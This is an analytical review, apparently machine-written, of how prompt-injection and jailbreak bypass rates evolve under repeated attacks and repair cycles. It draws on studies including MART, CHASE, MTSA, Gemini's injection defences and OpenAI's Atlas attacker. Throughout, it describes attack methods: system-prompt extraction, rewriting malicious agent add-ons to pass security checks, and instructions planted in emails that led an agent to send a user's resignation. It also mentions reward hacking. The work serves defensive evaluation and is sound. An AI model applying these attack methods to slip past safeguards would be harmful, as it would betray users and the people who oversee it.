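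The short tests don't fully fit the two-phase description. After 25 rounds, the highest scores for the defences that leaked without collapsing ranged from 0.05 to 0.70. A score of 0.70 most likely means that a reply contained two of the three secrets and the chatbot's name. At least one defence therefore had a serious leak by round 25, well before any of the critical leaks in the table. If the extended campaigns started afresh, two runs against the same defence progressed quite differently.

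Deep and colleagues warn that tests of fewer than 50 to 100 rounds may make a defence look much stronger than it is. Their results suggest that even 100 rounds may be too few, since two of the five defences would have finished a 100-round test without a critical leak.

A combination that included all the defences in the table never had a critical leak. Of 5,000 attacks on it, 23 leaked something, and the highest score was 0.10. Deep and colleagues say that every defence that relied on the model to protect itself "eventually broke", which is true of this combination only if leaking a fragment counts as breaking. They also claim "complete disclosure across all nine configurations tested", but their results contradict this for the combination and for two other set-ups that leaked nothing.

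The shape of the curve also differed between models in a further test, which used three models with their default safety settings and no added defence. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 disclosed everything within ten rounds, whereas the highest score for Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose in steps and reached 0.90 after 300 rounds. Each model attacked a copy of itself, so Claude's slower rise could come from a stronger target, a weaker attacker, or both.

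Nasr and colleagues' trained attacker shows a sudden rise that is harder to attribute to luck. It attacked Data Sentinel, a defence that tells a detector model to repeat a secret key and ignore the text that follows. If the detector fails to repeat the key, the defence treats the text as an attack. A successful attack must therefore let the detector repeat the key while still getting the main model to do a different task.

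The attacker's first prompts were simple and all scored poorly. Midway through training it found a few that partly worked, refined them rapidly, and settled on an attack that exploited details of the mechanism. The main model then did the attacker's task with more than 80% accuracy, about as well as a model without a defence. This curve shows the attacker's score during training, whereas the curves in Deep and colleagues' paper show the best score so far.

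Against other defences the score rose smoothly. One possible reason for the difference is that an attack on Data Sentinel has to satisfy two conditions at once.

### When no attack gets through

Only two of Deep and colleagues' nine set-ups leaked nothing, each over three campaigns of 500 rounds. One used only the rule that withholds any reply containing a piece of the system prompt, and the other combined that rule with all the other defences.

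The paper gives a total of 15,000 attacks, but six campaigns of 5,000 make 30,000. Either the total covers only one of the two set-ups or some campaigns were shorter than stated. If the total is wrong, it understates how much testing was done.

A larger problem is that the result was close to guaranteed. The scorer and the rule both look for exact text from the system prompt, so the rule would have blocked almost any reply that could have scored above zero, however good the attack was. More attacks of the same kind would test whether the code works as intended but provide little evidence about whether an attacker can get the secrets out.

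The scoring also affected which attacks the campaign bred. An attack that got the chatbot to disguise a password would have had no better chance of becoming a parent than one the chatbot refused. A fairer test would reward attacks that come close to producing a disguised secret.

An attacker may be able to learn the secret without the chatbot writing it. Deep and colleagues report that some attacks on other defences extracted information by watching how refusals changed with the input. A rule that blocks every reply containing the password could make this easier, because a blocked reply may confirm a correct guess. Deep and colleagues' scorer cannot detect this kind of leak because it checks only the text of each reply.

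The rule may also block many harmless replies. Any mention of the chatbot's name would have scored 0.10, and no reply scored above zero, so the rule probably stopped the chatbot from introducing itself. Deep and colleagues don't report a false-alarm rate.

The experiment didn't include attacks that build up over a conversation, and it tested the defences only on Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters off. The paper recommends that companies keep sensitive AI systems internal until tools such as Swept AI's have verified their defences. Since Swept AI sells that service, an independent replication would be especially useful. The experiment supports the claim that a rule in program code stops exact copies of a password, but not that the secrets were safe.

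A bypass rate of zero can also result from an assistant's design. Nasr and colleagues left out defences such as CaMeL, in which the assistant decides which tools to use before it reads any untrusted text. In most of their scenarios, planted text could not have changed that decision, so the attack was certain to fail. Such an assistant can do fewer tasks, because an assistant often needs to read an email before it can know what to do next.

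When a bypass rate of zero depends on a model's own resistance, it may not hold even after a long run of failed attacks. Willison (2026) discusses an AI assistant that withstood 6,000 attempts and concludes that this "provides no guarantees" against a more sophisticated attacker. If the attempts were independent, they would imply a success rate below about 0.05% for similar attacks, but that bound wouldn't apply to kinds of attack that nobody had tried.

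### More feedback, higher coverage

In Zhou's Proteus experiments, two attackers level off at different bypass rates against the same defence. Both rewrite malicious add-ons for AI agents to get them past a security check. The simpler attacker gets only the pass or fail result for its last version. Proteus also gets the reasons for the result, and advice based on what happened when an agent ran the add-on.

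Against the same defence, the simpler attacker succeeded with 42.9% of its seeds by round 2 and made no further gains in ten rounds, while Proteus reached 85% by round 5. The simpler attacker's plateau was therefore not the limit of what an attacker could achieve.

The size of the gap is uncertain. Zhou's cost table suggests that the simpler attacker had seven seeds, compared with 20 for Proteus. The simpler attacker's three successes out of seven give a 95% confidence interval of 16% to 75%, which overlaps with the interval of 64% to 95% for Proteus's 17 out of 20.

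In a smaller test against a stricter check, Proteus succeeded with four of five seeds when it was given the check's objections and three of five when it was given only the verdict. Zhou reports that the coverage curves had similar slopes in this test. Therefore, only the first comparison supports the claim that detailed feedback makes learning about eleven times as fast.

A comparison of Proteus with PyRIT, an attack tool from Microsoft, used 20 seeds for each method. Proteus succeeded with 16 and PyRIT with five. Sampling error is unlikely to explain a gap that wide. But PyRIT rewrote only the add-on's documentation, while Proteus could also change the add-on's code and combine several add-ons, so Proteus may have done better because it could change more, regardless of how it learned.

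The strength of the check affected when the curves levelled off. Zhou tested Proteus with all eight combinations of two attacking models, two target models and two checks.

| | SkillVetter | AI-Infra-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds with a success by round 5 | 55% to 90% | 40% to 80% |
| When most first successes came | Rounds 1 and 2 | Rounds 3 to 5 |
| Curves level by round 3 | 3 of 4 | None |
| Curves still rising at round 5 | At most 1 of 4 | All 4 |

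SkillVetter relies on a language model's judgement, while Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard also analyses the code. Five rounds were too few to show where bypass rates against AI-Infra-Guard level off. Some individual seeds failed against it for several rounds and then succeeded. For example, add-ons meant to gain extra privileges passed the check but did no harm until feedback from the test run led Proteus to a method that worked in round 3 or 4. Two seeds aimed at the software supply chain never succeeded against AI-Infra-Guard in any combination.

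### How much one short campaign can vary

Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *ACEA*, describe a platform on which any attack program can be tested against any defence placed in front of the same chatbot. The attacker sends one attack per round and receives hints based on earlier results. In the main experiment, each pairing ran for 30 rounds. The bypass rate is the share of those rounds in which the attacker achieved its declared aim, so it combines early and late attacks.

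Rates ranged from 0% to 70%, and most of the difference came from the chatbot's underlying model. The weakest defence asks a small language model one yes-or-no question about each input. With this defence in place, the attacker succeeded in 70% of rounds against Ministral 3B, a small model, and in none against a chatbot that probably ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro. (The platform hadn't recorded which model it used, so Shen and colleagues worked it out from request logs.)

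A bypass rate of zero may therefore have nothing to do with the defence. In one run, the weak filter had a perfect record although it blocked nothing, because the target model refused all 30 attacks by itself. Shen and colleagues report a separate rate that credits the defence only when it blocks or changes something, and the filter scored zero on this measure. To measure what a defence adds, a tester needs a target that would comply with at least some of the attacks without it.

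The repeated runs show how unreliable a single short campaign can be. Shen and colleagues ran the same attacker against the same defence and target three times and got bypass rates of 20%, 0% and 20%. If each attack had an independent 13.3% chance of success, the average across the three runs, a run of 30 would have no bypasses only about 1% of the time. The attacks within a run were probably not independent. Early attempts may have shaped later ones, or the runs may have differed in some other way. Most of the other pairings ran only once, so those with no bypasses might have had some in another run.

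Shen and colleagues don't publish round-by-round curves, and they say that the platform cannot detect when an attacker has stopped improving. In one separate run, an independently published attack tool faced a weak defence for 26 rounds. It succeeded in 10 of the first 13 rounds and in all of the last 13. This rise may reflect learning, but if the attacker's chance of success had stayed constant, all three failures would still have fallen in the first half about 11% of the time.

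### Newer models under repeated attempts

Some developers now publish bypass rates at several attempt counts in system cards, the safety documents that accompany a new model. The table gives prompt injection results from Anthropic's cards. They are as reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, by VentureBeat for Opus 4.6, and in Schneier's (2026) *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* for the rest.

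| Model and test | Within 1 attempt | Within more attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, older benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10, 63% within 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, using a graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, coding | 0% | 0% within 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, newer benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 |
| Claude Opus 5, newer benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 |
| Claude Mythos 5, newer benchmark | | 2.6% within 15 |
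| Claude Sonnet 5, newer benchmark | | 5.9% within 15 |
| Muse Spark (Meta), newer benchmark | | 16.5% within 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI), newer benchmark | | 20.0% within 15 |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI), newer benchmark | | 20.8% within 15 |

A low success rate for one attempt can become a high rate over many, though the rise slows down. If Opus 4.5 had failed independently on 4.7% of attempts in every scenario, attackers would have succeeded 38% of the time within ten attempts and more than 99% within 100. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. For Opus 5, the same calculation gives 3.0% within 15 attempts, and the measured rate was 2.0%.

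Bypass rates depend on the setting as well as the number of attempts. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface, attackers succeeded within 200 attempts 78.6% of the time without additional safeguards and 57.1% of the time with them, according to VentureBeat.

Results from the older and newer benchmarks can't be joined into one trend. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, says the newer one replaced the older because Claude models had nearly reached the best possible score. Anthropic developed the newer benchmark, which has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attack patterns, with the security company Gray Swan and the British and American government institutes for AI security and standards. Anthropic's models therefore lead on a test the company helped to build, though the institutes' involvement gives some reassurance.

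The use of a ready-made collection of 1,130 patterns also suggests that the 15 attempts are drawn from a fixed set, not bred from earlier attempts. If so, the figures show the effect of repeated attempts, and an attacker who breeds new attacks for Opus 5 might do better than 2.0%. The difference was large in Nasr and colleagues' results for GPT-5 Mini, where a fixed template broke no scenarios and the search program broke most of them.

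No attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios either, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. If those scenarios were a random sample of the ones that matter, the 95% upper bound on the share that the same attacks could break would be about 2.3%. In a contest with 464 participants and more than 272,000 attacks, however, attacks succeeded against all 13 models (Dziemian, 2026).

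OpenAI has tested GPT-5.6 against GPT-Red, an attacker it trained. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks worked on Sol, one of the model's three versions. In OpenAI's tests with instructions hidden in emails, web pages or files, the rate was 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. These are rates per attempt. At 0.05%, an attacker who sent 1,000 independent attacks would have about a 39% chance of at least one success, but successes may cluster on a few weak points, which would lower that chance.

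Other developers have published less than Anthropic about repeated attempts, according to VentureBeat, which compared their safety documents after Anthropic released the system card for Opus 4.8 in May 2026. Anthropic gave bypass rates for 1, 10 and 100 attempts on one benchmark, and for 1 and 200 attempts on coding and computer use. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 had a single score based on known attacks, and Google had published no prompt-injection test for Gemini 3. Meta used AgentDojo but did not show how the rate changes with more attempts.

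## Bypass rates against a defence repaired between rounds

In all of those tests, the model stayed the same while the testers attacked it. When the developer repairs the defence after each round, the testers breed the next round's attacks from the successful ones, and the developer trains the defence on those same successful attacks, paired with the replies it should have given.

The bypass rate now depends on both the attacks and the version of the defence they are tested against. Let R(i, j) be the share of round i's attacks that get past the version used in round j. A tester can follow four rates from round to round.

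| Rate in round t | Attacks | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Newly bred rate, R(t, t) | This round's | This round's |
| Replay rate, R(1, t) | Round 1's | This round's |
| Rate against the original defence, R(t, 1) | This round's | Round 1's |
| Held-out rate | A fixed set from outside the campaign | This round's |

If the newly bred rate stays at 30% for five rounds, perhaps neither side has changed, or the attacker and the defence have improved at the same pace. The replay rate and the rate against the original defence can distinguish these cases, because each keeps one side fixed.

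### Rounds with human attackers

In 2019, Dinan and colleagues filled in most of this grid by scoring every version of their detector on offensive messages from every round, all held back from training. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of offensive messages that the detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Higher scores are better for the defence.

| Messages from | Original detector | After repair 1 | After repair 2 | After repair 3 |
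|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 0 | 71.8 | 79.0 | 78.2 |
| Round 2 | 0 | 0 | 64.4 | 62.1 |
| Round 3 | 0 | 32.1 | 0 | 59.9 |

The zeros occur because a message counted only if it got past both the original detector and the newest one. Each repair worked on the kind of message that had prompted it, though the scores fell slightly each time (71.8, 64.4, 59.9). The later versions also kept their scores on old messages, because the researchers trained each one on all the rounds so far. In each round, the crowdworkers still found another 1,000 messages that got past the newest detector.

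The score of 32.1 looks odd because the once-repaired detector caught some of the third round's messages, while the twice-repaired one caught none. The workers had picked those messages for getting past the twice-repaired detector and hadn't tried them on the once-repaired one, so any detector that made slightly different mistakes would have caught a few. The score therefore doesn't show that the second repair did damage. For the same reason, attacks tuned to one version of a model tend to look weak against any other version, whether or not the developer has improved it.

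Dinan and colleagues also collected 3,000 offensive messages from workers who had no detector to beat. A detector trained on these messages scored 41.8 on the three rounds of attacks combined, compared with 67.6 for the one trained on attacks. About 18% of the ordinary offensive messages contained an obscenity, compared with 2.6% of the first round's attacks and 1.2% of the third's. The repairs lowered the score from 83.3 to 78.0 on the Wikipedia comments that the researchers had used to build the original detector.

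Meta used human rounds on a much larger scale for Llama 2, a chat model it released in 2023. *MART* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) reports that the effort involved more than 350 people and 14 batches of prompts over several months. Meta reported violations per person-hour, the number of prompts that drew a forbidden reply divided by the testers' total hours. If ten testers find 40 such prompts in an eight-hour day, the figure is 0.5.

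The number of violations found per person-hour accounts for the time it takes to think of an attack, which a bypass rate leaves out. One tester might send 20 quick attacks in an hour and another four careful ones, with each finding two bypasses. Their bypass rates would be 10% and 50%, but both would have found two violations per person-hour. This number falls when the defence improves, but also when testers get tired or run out of ideas.

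### MART: four iterations

Ge and colleagues, most of them at Meta, wanted to replace most of this human work with a language model, using a method called Multi-round Automatic Red-Teaming (MART). The attacker and the target started as the same 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model, which the researchers had trained to follow instructions but not specifically to resist attacks. They wrote about 2,400 attack prompts by hand, used about 1,700 for training and kept the rest as a test set called SafeEval. They first trained the attacker to turn one prompt into another on the same subject and in the same style. Each iteration then has four steps.

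1. The attacker takes the prompts that worked in the previous iteration and writes similar ones.
2. The target answers them.
3. Two reward models, which estimate how people would rate a reply, score each answer for safety and for helpfulness.
4. Prompts that drew unsafe replies go into the attacker's training set, each paired with its parent. Replies that score well on both safety and helpfulness go into the target's training set.

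The fourth step makes the two loops less alike than they seem. The target usually gives one reply per prompt, so a successful attack leaves no good reply to learn from, and the target learns mostly from its good replies to failed attacks. These replies can still help because the failed prompts come from the same attacker and resemble the ones that worked.

Ge and colleagues departed from this scheme twice. In the first iteration, good replies were scarce, so they generated more by putting a safety instruction before the prompts. In the last iteration, they generated several replies to each prompt. The helpfulness score keeps curt refusals out of the training set. In one example, a reply that rejected a request as a harmful stereotype scored 0.91 for safety but was excluded because it scored only 0.27 for helpfulness.

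The next table shows the share of replies that the safety model classified as violations. Anthropic Harmless is a public set of attack prompts that was not used in training.

| | Before | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 | Iteration 3 | Iteration 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeEval | 31.4% | 15.4% | 10.1% | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| Anthropic Harmless | 26.7% | 15.1% | 10.0% | 7.3% | 6.9% |
| Newly bred attacks | | 29.7% | 31.9% | 20.3% | 10.2% |

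In iteration 2, the bypass rate on SafeEval fell by a third, while the rate for newly bred attacks rose slightly. SafeEval never changes, so a fall there must come from the defence. The new attacks come from a model that has just trained on the attacks that succeeded in the previous iteration, so they concentrate on the weaknesses that remain. SafeEval alone would have shown steady progress, even though the bypass rate for new attacks did not fall until iteration 3.

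The ratio between the two rates also shows how well the attacker kept up with the defence. A newly bred attack was 1.9 times as likely to succeed as a SafeEval prompt in iteration 1 and 3.5 times as likely in iteration 3, but only 2.1 times as likely in iteration 4. The attacker was falling behind by then, perhaps because the defence had become much stronger, or because the attacker had become worse by learning from a shrinking set of successes. Running the last attacker against the original model would help to distinguish these explanations.

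Ge and colleagues stopped after iteration 4, when 10% of the attacker's prompts still worked, because bypasses had become too scarce to train on. At that rate, 1,000 new prompts yield about 100 bypasses, compared with about 300 in the first two iterations. The researchers suggest that further progress would need attacks from other sources, such as human testers or GCG.

### Why people saw a smaller improvement

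On SafeEval, the safety model measured an 84.7% fall in violations, but human judges measured only 53.7%.

| Test set | Safety model, before and after | Fall | Human judges, before and after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeEval | 31.4%, 4.8% | 84.7% | 17.2%, 8.0% | 53.7% |
| Anthropic Harmless | 26.7%, 6.9% | 74% | 12.1%, 4.9% | 60% |

Reward hacking is an obvious possible explanation, because the same safety model chose the target's training replies and then scored the result. The target may have learned to write replies that score well whether or not they are safe. Ge and colleagues ran the human evaluation to check for this.

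Results for other models in the same test suggest a simpler explanation than reward hacking. On SafeEval, the safety model flagged 2.9% of ChatGPT's replies and 2.7% of GPT-4's, while people flagged about twice as many (5.7% and 5.6%), even though MART had trained neither model. For the unrepaired LLaMA model, the safety model instead flagged nearly twice as many replies as people did. A safety model that overcounts violations by unsafe models and undercounts those by safe ones will exaggerate any repair, even if nothing has learned to exploit it. Reward hacking may have added to the gap, but it isn't needed to explain these figures.

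### CHASE: more bypasses, less harm

Markasserithodi and colleagues ran three cycles with a smaller target, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They gave their attacker, the 14-billion-parameter model Hermes 4, no examples of jailbreaks. They instructed it only to rewrite a harmful request while keeping its aim, and it had to learn from rewards which rewrites worked.

The repair in each cycle has two stages. In the first cycle, the researchers collected about 800 plain harmful requests, which the target already refused, and about 800 rewrites that had got past it. They trained the target with GRPO, giving no reward for complying and at least 0.55 for refusing, with more for a well-reasoned refusal. This raised the share of rewrites the target refused from zero to 48%. GRPO had little signal to learn from, because the target usually either refused every time or complied every time when given the same prompt.

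In the second stage, they sampled many replies to each rewrite and kept the best refusal, or had another model write one if none of the replies refused. They then trained the target on equal parts of these refusals, refusals of plain requests, and helpful replies to harmless requests.

Markasserithodi and colleagues tested each version with five attacks not used in training, running each attack on two sets of 100 requests. The table shows StrongREJECT scores, which run from 0 to 1, averaged across the two sets.

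| Attack | Original model | After cycle 1 | After cycle 2 | After cycle 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| TAP | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| AutoDAN | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| PAP (persuasion) | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Translation | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Mean | 0.479 | 0.272 | 0.162 | 0.115 |

The first cycle removed 43% of the harm, the second removed 40% of what remained, and the third removed 29% of what was left after that. PAIR held up best. It rewrites its prompt in response to the target's refusals, whereas the training attacks were single rewrites. After the third cycle, the target still refused fewer than half of PAIR's attacks, so the low score of 0.25 partly reflects vague or unconvincing replies. Translation into rare languages became slightly more effective than before the repairs. Markasserithodi and colleagues think the training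 weakened the model's safety in other languages.

The attacker's bypass rate rose in every cycle, which seems to contradict this progress. The last column of the next table shows the average score of a bypass, which is the average score of all attacks divided by the bypass rate.

| Cycle | Bypass rate | Average score, all attacks | Average score, bypasses only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 0.47 | 0.92 |
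| 2 | 62% | 0.24 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 76% | 0.22 | 0.29 |

A bypass here is any reply that the judge doesn't class as a refusal. In the first cycle, nearly every bypass was specific and convincing. By the third cycle, three quarters of the attacks produced a bypass, but most of these replies were of little use. A developer who tracked only the bypass rate would have concluded that the repairs were making the model worse.

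Markasserithodi and colleagues attribute this to the attacker, which could no longer get past the defence while keeping the harmful aim. The repair may also have contributed, because it gave a higher reward to refusals that steer the user towards safe information, and a judge could easily mistake such a refusal for a weak answer. Reading a sample of the replies would show how much each explanation matters.

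The defence's improvement in the last cycle was also less consistent than the averages suggest. The harm score under the attacker's own prompts fell from 0.167 to 0.128 on one of the two request sets but only from 0.311 to 0.306 on the other, even though the scores under the five outside attacks were still falling.

### Whether a repair works on other attacks

A repair could teach a model to recognise harmful aims in general, or only the style of the attacks it has seen. Markasserithodi and colleagues tested this by repeating their first repair with PAIR's attacks in place of their own attacker's. The repaired model's score under PAIR fell by 87% on one request set and 72% on the other. Its score under TAP fell by 9% and 13%, and its score under PAP rose by 1% on one set and fell by 8% on the other. The repair with their own attacker's rewrites lowered the PAIR score less (by 28% and 20%)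 but roughly halved the scores under TAP and PAP.

The choice of training attacks therefore made a large difference. Markasserithodi and colleagues believe that their attacker found more general tricks because it had no templates to copy. The experiment can't confirm this, since their rewrites may have been more varied than PAIR's prompts. Ge and colleagues similarly found that training the target on GCG's attacks, which end in strings of odd characters, brought only a mediocre improvement on SafeEval's ordinary sentences.

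Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MTSA*, trained models to resist attacks carried out over conversations of up to five turns. In each of three iterations, the attacker and the target both learned from their conversations with each other. The table shows how often attacks succeeded against Zephyr-7B-beta, a small open model. ActorAttack and RedQueen are multi-turn attacks that Guo and colleagues left out of training, and BeaverTails consists of single prompts.

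| Attack | Original model | After repair 1 | After repair 2 | After repair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTSA's third attacker | 74.5% | 42.5% | 30.5% | 23.5% |
| ActorAttack | 43.5% | 24.5% | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| RedQueen | 57.5% | 31.0% | 24.5% | 19.5% |
| BeaverTails | 24.5% | 16.5% | 14.0% | 11.5% |

The rates fell by about half or more in every row, and by two thirds or more in some, so these repairs carried over to other attacks, including single prompts. Guo and colleagues also ran each generation of their attacker against the original model, and the bypass rates were 67%, 71% and 74.5%. Both sides therefore improved, but the defence improved much more. The attacker's gain of 7.5 points could be partly chance, since the test used only 200 goals.

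The third attacker and the third repair came out of the same iteration, so the attacker had learned from conversations with the previous version of the target. Its 23.5% bypass rate was therefore measured against a version it had not trained against. No rate is reported for a fourth attacker trained against the final version. That attacker would probably have done better, and its rate is the one a developer would most want to know.

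Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak-Zero*, measured the effect of retraining the attacker. The attacker was Gemma 3 27B and the target was a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, which they trained to refuse the attacks that had succeeded in each round. They left the attacker unchanged in one campaign, and in the other they retrained it before each round on fresh results from the newest target. An attack counted as successful only if all five of the target's replies to it were unsafe. The rates are averages over 14 categories of harm.

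| Repairs so far | Attacker left as it was | Attacker retrained |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.1% | 48.4% |
| 1 | 17.5% | 42.1% |
| 2 | 13.7% | 39.4% |

Two repairs cut the bypass rate by 35% when the attacker stayed the same, but by only 19% when the attacker was retrained too. The retrained attacker covered about 300 distinct topics per 1,000 successful attacks in every round, while the unchanged attacker's count fell from 196 to 165. Part of the difference may come from the repairs themselves, because the two campaigns trained the target on different attacks and so produced different repaired models.

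The retrained attacker's rate fell far less than MART's. MART's attacker and target were the same size, whereas Hu and colleagues' attacker had more than three times as many parameters as its target. Its bypass rate was near 40%, so it also had plenty of successes to learn from. The defence was repaired only twice, so the results don't show whether the rate would have levelled off or kept falling.

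### What repairs cost

Guo and colleagues reran MART on the same two models to compare how much MART and their own repairs each reduced the models' usefulness on ordinary requests. AlpacaEval, like MT-Bench, measures this usefulness, and higher scores are better.

| Model and repair | MT-Bench, before and after | AlpacaEval, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-beta, MTSA | 6.76, 6.78 | 78.35, 77.45 |
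| Zephyr-7B-beta, MART | 6.76, 6.46 | 78.35, 74.81 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, MTSA | 5.64, 5.57 | 71.39, 70.21 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, MART | 5.64, 5.31 | 71.39, 66.15 |

MTSA barely lowered the target's scores on these tests. In each iteration, Guo and colleagues mixed 1,000 harmless prompts with the 600 attack goals and rewarded the target for helpfulness as well as safety. MART did somewhat worse in Guo and colleagues' tests than in Ge and colleagues' own, where helpfulness scores fell by 3% to 4% between the first and fourth iterations but barely changed on AlpacaEval.

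MTSA's effect on wrongful refusals is unclear. Guo and colleagues report a 5.62% increase, but their main results show the error rate on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that look harmful, falling from 28.3% to 23.1% for Zephyr and from 34.0% to 25.2% for Llama 2. The two results may come from different tests, or one of them may be wrong.

CHASE reduced the model's usefulness much more. After one cycle, the model lost nearly two points on MT-Bench, mostly because its answers in mathematics, science and the humanities got worse. The repaired model answered only 44.4% of XSTest's 250 harmless requests. It answered 96% of those about public figures but 8% of those set in a game or a story.

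Markasserithodi and colleagues regard this pattern as a strength, because fiction and role play are the most common disguises for jailbreaks. They cite an earlier study in which 98% of the jailbreaks people had shared online involved some kind of pretending. Refusing to discuss stories may be a small loss for a banking assistant, but it would make the same model nearly useless to a novelist. Part of the defence's low harm score would also come from refusing a whole kind of request.

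They measured these side effects only after the first cycle. Some of the later fall in the mean harm score, from 0.272 to 0.115, may therefore have come from refusing more requests of every kind.

### Google's repair and the replay test

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how Google trained Gemini 2.5 to ignore instructions planted in emails, calendar entries and other material it reads. The researchers first wrote a wide range of conversations in which the assistant uses tools such as email and calendars. They then ran three attack programs against the model and used the results to generate thousands of planted texts that worked.

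To get an example of the right behaviour for each successful attack, the researchers then added a warning to the prompt that told the model not to reveal private information. A second model checked the new replies, and the researchers kept only those that carried out the user's request and ignored the planted text. They trained Gemini on these examples and added reinforcement learning, which rewards good behaviour without needing an example answer.

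Google first tested the repaired model, Gemini 2.5, by replaying old attacks. These were 1,799 prompts containing planted texts tuned to Gemini 2.0, and they succeeded 92% of the time against Gemini 2.0 but 18% of the time against Gemini 2.5. The drop looked more impressive because the prompts used five tools that the repair had not covered.

The researchers then ran the attack programs against Gemini 2.5 itself. The table shows how often the best planted text from each program got the assistant to pass on a user's passport number. TAP and Actor Critic write ordinary sentences, while Beam Search adds random word fragments.

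| Attack program | Tool | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | Email | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| TAP | Calendar | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor Critic | Email | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Actor Critic | Calendar | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | Email | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Beam Search | Calendar | 98.6% | 0% |

The average bypass rate fell from 89% to 42%, but an attacker can choose whichever attack program works best. With TAP, the rate for the calendar fell by only about five points. TAP also needed half as many queries to find its best text for the calendar, 2,160 to Gemini 2.5 compared with 4,320 to Gemini 2.0. Google concludes that without the fresh attacks it would have overestimated the new model's robustness.

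The contrast between 18% and 94.6% is somewhat overstated, because 18% is the average replay rate for many old attacks and 94.6% is the rate for the best new one. A larger problem is that Gemini 2.5 differs from Gemini 2.0 in much more than the repair. Attacks tuned to one model often work less well against another, as the third round of Dinan and colleagues' grid showed, so some of the fall from 92% to 18% might have happened without any repair. To find out, Google would have needed a version of Gemini 2.5 without the security training.

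The change of model may also have hidden part of the repair's effect. Google found that more capable models were sometimes easier to attack because they follow instructions better, including planted ones. It thinks this may explain why success rates fell less for the attacks in ordinary language than for Beam Search.

Google had trained Gemini on attacks that used email but not on any that used the calendar, and the evidence is mixed on whether the repair extended to calendar attacks. TAP's rate fell much less for the calendar than for email, as one would expect if the model had learned mainly about email. But the rates for Actor Critic and Beam Search fell more for the calendar. All three programs had also supplied attacks for the training, so, as Google acknowledges, the test gives little evidence about other kinds of attack.

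CHASE shows the same contrast between old and new attacks within one repaired model. After the first cycle, PAIR attacks transferred from another model never succeeded on JailbreakBench, one of the two request sets. When PAIR generated new attacks on the repaired model for requests from the same benchmark, the model refused only 11% of them, the same share as before the repair. The replies were somewhat less useful, and the average score fell from 0.71 to 0.57. The two tests used different judges, but that is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

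Old attacks are still worth keeping because they show whether a later update has reopened a weakness, and they sometimes work better than new ones. Before the repair, Google had tested eight add-on defences with three attack programs each. In eight of the 24 combinations, attacks tuned to the undefended model did better than attacks tuned to the defended one. The researchers suspect that some defences give an attack program misleading feedback without making the model safer. A low bypass rate for new attacks can therefore overstate a defence's strength too, so a tester should run both old and new attacks.

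Google doesn't rely on the repair alone. Adding the warning from the training procedure to Gemini 2.5's prompt cut TAP's success rate for the calendar from 94.6% to 6.2%. With the same warning but without the repair, Gemini 2.0 had a rate of 10.8%, so most of the protection came from the warning. The researchers caution that the warning probably suits this simple test too well, and that it would get in the way when a user wants to share private data. They cite Gemini 2.5's high ranking on a public leaderboard, where people vote for the better of two replies, as evidence that the repair did no general harm, but that ranking would hardly change if false alarms rose.

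### OpenAI's browsing agent

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a repair cycle for a product already in use. Atlas is a web browser with an agent that can read pages, click and type for the user. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack this agent. Before producing a final attack, the attacking model can test a draft in a simulator, which returns the agent's full reasoning and actions. It can revise and retest the draft several times.

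OpenAI's attacker gets more feedback than an outsider does, because OpenAI doesn't show users the agent's full reasoning. The company hopes that this advantage, together with its computing power, will let it find new kinds of attack before criminals do. In one example, the attacker planted instructions in an email. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

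When its attacker finds a new class of attack, OpenAI trains a new version of the agent on it, prioritising attacks that the current version fails to resist. It also uses records of successful attacks to improve the monitoring, the agent's safety instructions and other safeguards around the model. In December 2025, OpenAI announced that it had released a newly trained version to all Atlas users after its attacker discovered such a class. OpenAI can also add techniques that it sees real attackers use, which its own attacker might never find.

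OpenAI expects to repeat this cycle indefinitely and considers prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Its account gives no bypass rates for old attacks replayed on the new version or for attacks bred against it. It shows that the company found and patched a weakness, but not how much harder the next one was to find.

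## Why bypass rates level off

When a bypass rate stops rising, it is tempting to conclude that the attacker has found nearly all the weaknesses. The argument has four premises:

1. The attacker kept adapting until the end of the campaign.
2. An attacker that keeps adapting will find more weaknesses if many remain.
3. Each new weakness raises the measured bypass rate.
4. The rate stopped rising.

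If all four were true, few weaknesses would remain. But the curve itself supports only the fourth.

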